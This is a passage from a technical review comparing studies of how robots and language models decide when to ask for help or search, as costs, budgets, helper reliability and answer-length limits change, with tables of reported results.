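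A threshold like HULA's is easier to change because it needs no retraining. If an agent estimates the value of each request, the designer can compare that estimate with the new cost. This gives the right decisions at the five junctions, where answers have no later effects. In navigation, the value of asking now also depends on how often the agent will ask later, so estimates learned at the old cost become less accurate as the new cost gets further from it.

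Moving a threshold also can't make up for a poor signal. Singh and colleagues tested Chi and colleagues' confusion rule, which asks for help when the two most probable moves have similar probabilities. The robot had to put moved objects back in their places, and an expert could take over for single steps:

| Rule for asking | Share of steps by the expert | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion, lower threshold | 48% | 81.4% |
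| Confusion, higher threshold | 63% | 89.9% |
| Learned help policy | 39% | 90.4% |

A higher threshold made the robot ask for help and succeed more often, but the learned policy did slightly better with far fewer expert steps.

### A user's preference as an input

Singh and colleagues wanted one policy that could serve users with different amounts of patience. They first trained an agent in 45 scenes to search simulated homes for an object such as an apple, then froze its network. A small second network learned to use the frozen agent's internal memory to choose, at every step, whether the agent or an expert makes the next move. The expert is a program that knows the shortest route.

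The help network earns nothing for success, but it loses points in three ways:

- 10 points if the task fails
- 1 point for the first request in an episode
- 0.01 points for each step that the expert takes

The large first charge is meant to encourage the agent to finish without any help. Later charges are small because a person who has already stopped work loses little by giving another instruction. The charge falls after the first request, whereas AVLEN's rises.

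If failure costs F points and the expert takes n steps, help pays for itself when

increase in the chance of success > (1 + 0.01n) / F

Ignoring discounting, and with 17 expert steps, about the average in one of the tests, help has to raise the chance of success by 11.7 percentage points to be worthwhile when the failure penalty F is 10, and by 3.9 points when F is 30. When F is 1, asking is never worthwhile, because the penalty for the first request alone is as large as the penalty for failing.

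Singh and colleagues represented different users by varying the penalty for failure, F, from 1 to 30 while keeping the charges for help fixed. Only the ratio of F to the charges affects which policy is best, so doubling F has the same effect as halving both charges.

Each training episode used one randomly chosen value of F throughout. The program looked up that value in a table and gave the network the corresponding embedding, a list of 12 numbers. Training adjusted these numbers along with the network, so the network learned to ask more readily when the embedding stood for a costly failure. After training, there are no rewards, but the user can still change how often the agent asks by choosing another value of F from the table.

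The frozen agent succeeded in 52% of episodes without help. A single help policy, given different inputs, raised success by 16 percentage points when the expert took 4% of the steps, and to over 92% when the expert took 17%. An agent that received help at random steps needed the expert for 41% of steps to exceed 90%. The learned policy also did better than the confusion rule at every level of help, although the random-help and confusion-rule agents had trained in all the scenes and Singh and colleagues' agent had trained in only three quarters of them.

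Success improved more than the directness of the routes. Singh and colleagues explain that under a good help policy, the agent should ask only after searching thoroughly, and by then it has taken a long route. A user who cares about speed would want the agent to ask earlier, but none of their settings represents that preference.

The table contains only the settings used in training, so a user can't enter a new one, such as a penalty of 50. Singh and colleagues' method therefore offers a fixed set of choices, which is also their criticism of separate policies, though their method covers the whole set in one round of training. They also kept the setting constant within each episode, so the results don't show what happens if a user loses patience halfway through a task.

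The user can't choose a maximum number of requests either. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues made the expert available for at most 20 steps per episode. The learned policy succeeded in 70% of episodes and the confusion rule in 61%. Without the cap, a learned policy had succeeded in 86% of episodes with an average of 17 expert steps. If the two learned policies were otherwise similar, some episodes must have needed far more help than the average. The cap was the same in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show how a policy performs under a different cap.

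### A budget as an input

A policy that takes its remaining budget as an input gets some practice with small budgets during training, because a robot that starts with three requests has one left after using two. But it usually reaches that point late in an episode, so starting with only one request would still be unfamiliar. A designer who wants the policy to work with several budgets should therefore also vary the starting budget during training.

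Nguyen and colleagues gave their towel-finding robot its remaining budget as an input, but they always set the budget so that help could cover 40% of steps. Their results therefore don't show whether the robot would adapt if a user halved or doubled this share.

Sun and colleagues provide better evidence on adaptation, although their language models searched Wikipedia instead of asking for help. The results may not carry over to human helpers, who give advice rather than documents and have to interrupt their own work to answer.

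The models trained with budgets of one to five searches. For the first 100 of 500 training steps, the budget fell gradually from five to one, and the program showed before every turn how many searches the model had used and how many remained. For the other 400 steps, the program stated only the total budget at the start, and it chose a budget more often if the model's accuracy lagged at that budget. In one model's training, a budget of one soon came up about 30% of the time and a budget of five about 12%.

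Sun and colleagues then tested budgets of six to eight searches, which were larger than any used in training. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, while a model trained for a fixed budget levelled off at around 37%. That set has only 125 questions, so the gain from five to eight searches is two or three questions. Accuracy also kept rising on two much larger sets, which makes the result more convincing. However, eight searches is not far beyond five, and the tests don't show how the models would perform with a much larger budget, such as fifty.

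One example shows how a fixed-budget agent can leave searches unused. The question was when the people who captured Malakoff, a fortification in the Crimean War, came to the region around Philipsburg in Sint Maarten. The agent could search six times but stopped after two and answered 1631, the year the Dutch founded the town. Sun and colleagues' model used four searches and found that the French, who had captured Malakoff, arrived in 1625. They chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

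#### Displaying the remaining budget

Showing the model how many searches remained helped early in training, but doing so for too long hurt. A model trained with the display throughout was noticeably less accurate when it had to work without it at test time, especially with small budgets. The model trained without the display in the later steps did no better when the display was restored.

An agent may still need to know its remaining budget. A language model can work this out by subtracting the past searches in its context from the total. A navigation network has to keep count in its memory, so it probably benefits more from being given the number at every step.

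#### A hidden cost per search

The models may have learned to adapt from the reward as well as from the limit itself. A correct answer earned a bonus that grew with the share of the budget left unused, and one search used all of a budget of one but only a fifth of a budget of five. Sun and colleagues also adjusted the bonus by comparing attempts at the same question, but the basic effect was that each search reduced the bonus less as the budget grew.

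A bonus for unused searches could teach a model to skip useful ones, so Sun and colleagues compared a model trained with the bonus to a version trained without it. Both answered about 12,500 questions, with up to five searches per question. The model trained with the bonus missed 77 questions that the other answered correctly, and in 41 of these cases it had stopped with searches left. It correctly answered 417 questions that the other missed. The bonus therefore seems to rarely make the model skip searches it needs, though this comparison can't detect useful searches that both models skipped.

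### A missing or less reliable helper

In *Good Time to Ask*, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent an input that showed whether the helper was present. Removing the helper from some training episodes worked less well in new kitchens than it had in familiar ones:

| Training episodes with the helper | New kitchens, helper present | New kitchens, helper absent | New kitchens and objects, helper present | New kitchens and objects, helper absent |
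|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.6% | – | 11.9% |
| 25% | 35.7% | 23.1% | 6.6% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 50.1% | 18.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| All | 71.4% | 1.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% |

In new kitchens with familiar objects, removing the helper from a quarter of training episodes raised unaided success from 1.3% to 18.1% but lowered success with help from 71.4% to 50.1%. On these figures, mixed training produces more successes overall only if the helper is absent in more than 56% of episodes. When the objects were new too, both agents with mixed training did worse with help than an agent that had never had help.

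One reason may be that these agents had less practice at using answers. Even in familiar kitchens with the helper present, requests made up 23% of actions for the agent trained with help in 75% of episodes and 16% for the agent trained with help in 25%, compared with 35% for the agent that had always had help. One in seven of the 25% agent's requests came straight after another request, when the answer couldn't provide any new information.

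Keeping two policies would work better in new kitchens. If the helper is present, a designer could use the agent that always had help during training, and if the helper is absent, one that trained with little or no help. This is possible because the helper was present or absent for the whole episode. Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when an agent loses its helper partway through the task, as it does when its budget runs out.

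Freezing the task agent avoids this dependence. In Singh and colleagues' system, the network that searches for objects never trains with help, so it keeps its 52% success rate when the expert is unavailable. But a frozen agent also can't learn from the expert, and may ask for help repeatedly in the same situation.

Singh and colleagues also tested one help policy with different helpers, without retraining it. In 131 episodes, the helper was the original route program, one of 11 people, or a version of the program that sometimes moved at random:

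| Helper | Share of steps by the helper | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Route program | 11.1% | 87.7% |
| People | 12.3% | 81.6% |
| Route program with 40% random moves | 12.0% | 80.2% |
| Route program with 80% random moves | 19.9% | 61.8% |
| None | 0% | 55.7% |

The policy worked well with people. When they failed, it was often only because they ended the episode within sight of the object but more than the permitted metre away. With a very poor helper, the agent asked much more often and gained little. Its inputs didn't indicate that the answers had become less useful, so it couldn't decide that they were no longer worth the cost.

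### Harder or unfamiliar tasks

Telling an agent its budget doesn't help if it can't recognise a difficult task. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a robot can learn not to ask for help because it has memorised its training routes. In a new building, that robot receives the same budget input as before, so the input doesn't indicate that the routes are now unfamiliar.

The way Singh and colleagues divided their data probably reduces this problem. They trained the help policy in 15 scenes that the frozen agent had never seen, so the policy learned from the mistakes the agent makes in unfamiliar homes. They said they did this to imitate a designer who receives a finished agent and has only a little new data. Training on six scenes instead of 15 lowered success by only 2 percentage points, so a designer may not need to set aside many scenes.

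In *Learning to Ask*, half the training problems carried the label "call", but the trained small language model called for help far more often on hard problems than on easy ones. It had therefore learned to respond to difficulty rather than to call at a fixed rate. On harder mathematics problems, it also tended to call earlier in its reasoning, although the labels didn't specify when to call. On coding problems, it usually wrote a complete solution before asking, whatever the difficulty.

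This flexibility directs help to the problems that need it, but it also makes the amount of help depend on the mix of problems. If a user switched from the relatively easy MATH500 problems to AIME competition problems, the agent would make about four times as many calls to the larger model. A designer with a limited total number of calls would have to tell the agent to be more selective.

### Whether language models know what they will need

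A language model can receive a new budget in its instructions, without any special input or retraining. To plan with it, the model also has to judge how much it will need for the rest of the task. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgment in five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2 Instant and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The budgets limited tokens, turns, or a simulated warehouse's money, time and storage space, not requests for help.

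The researchers first ran each model on the tasks without a limit and recorded its usage. They then replayed each run, stopping at every turn except the last to tell the model the limit and its usage so far. At each stop, the model had to estimate a range for what it would still need or report that it could no longer finish within the limit.

Across all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models underestimated their remaining needs more often than they overestimated. On real software bugs, the models' estimated range contained the true amount in only 6.5–44.3% of estimates for successful runs. Since the models knew how much they had already used, poor counting can't explain these errors. Success at the tasks was only weakly related to the quality of the estimates.

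In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth. Similarly, Sowietzki and colleagues' coordinating model mostly asked for advice late in a task.

A model this optimistic about finishing soon may not ask for help at all or, if it does ask, may use its requests too freely because it doesn't expect to need them later. Lin and colleagues tested only estimates, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

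The estimates are still useful. Stopping a run as soon as the model labeled the task impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6–4.2 percentage points. A designer could use the same signal to trigger a request for help. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary request instead of a lost task, but many requests would come late.

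Training improved some estimates more than others. On box-pushing puzzles, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples. Even after further training with rewards, its estimated ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time, up from 10.5% before any training. When Lin and colleagues moved trained models to a different kind of task, the models kept just 17–36% of the reward they had earned on the original one. A model that has learned to budget for one kind of task may therefore need more training for another.

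### When the permitted length of an answer changes

A user may also change how long each answer can be. *Learning to Ask* compares six limits, from 512 to 16,384 tokens, but it trains a separate question-writing model for each limit and tests that model only at the same limit. The results therefore show how questions differ between models trained for different limits, but not how a model's questions change when it is given a limit it wasn't trained for.

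When answers had to be short, the question writers more often asked about a narrower subproblem instead of handing over the whole task. A question earned a reward only if it was complete, the answer stayed within the length limit, and the small model then solved the problem. The reward did not directly favor narrow questions, so the question writers must have learned that these succeeded more often under small limits.

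The instructions about length matched the limit less closely. On mathematics problems, models typically asked for five to seven lines of prose under the 512-token limit and 300 tokens under the 16,384-token limit, which is less than 2% of that limit. If a user raised the limit after training, a model that had learned to request a few lines would probably keep doing so and leave most of the extra length unused.

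Replacing the adviser (the larger model) can make the same limit tighter, because some advisers reason at length before they answer and may reach the limit before they finish reasoning. The small model generally kept much of its advantage with unfamiliar advisers that answered directly. When an adviser's reasoning was cut off, the small model still benefited if it could read the unfinished reasoning, but its performance could fall substantially if it couldn't.
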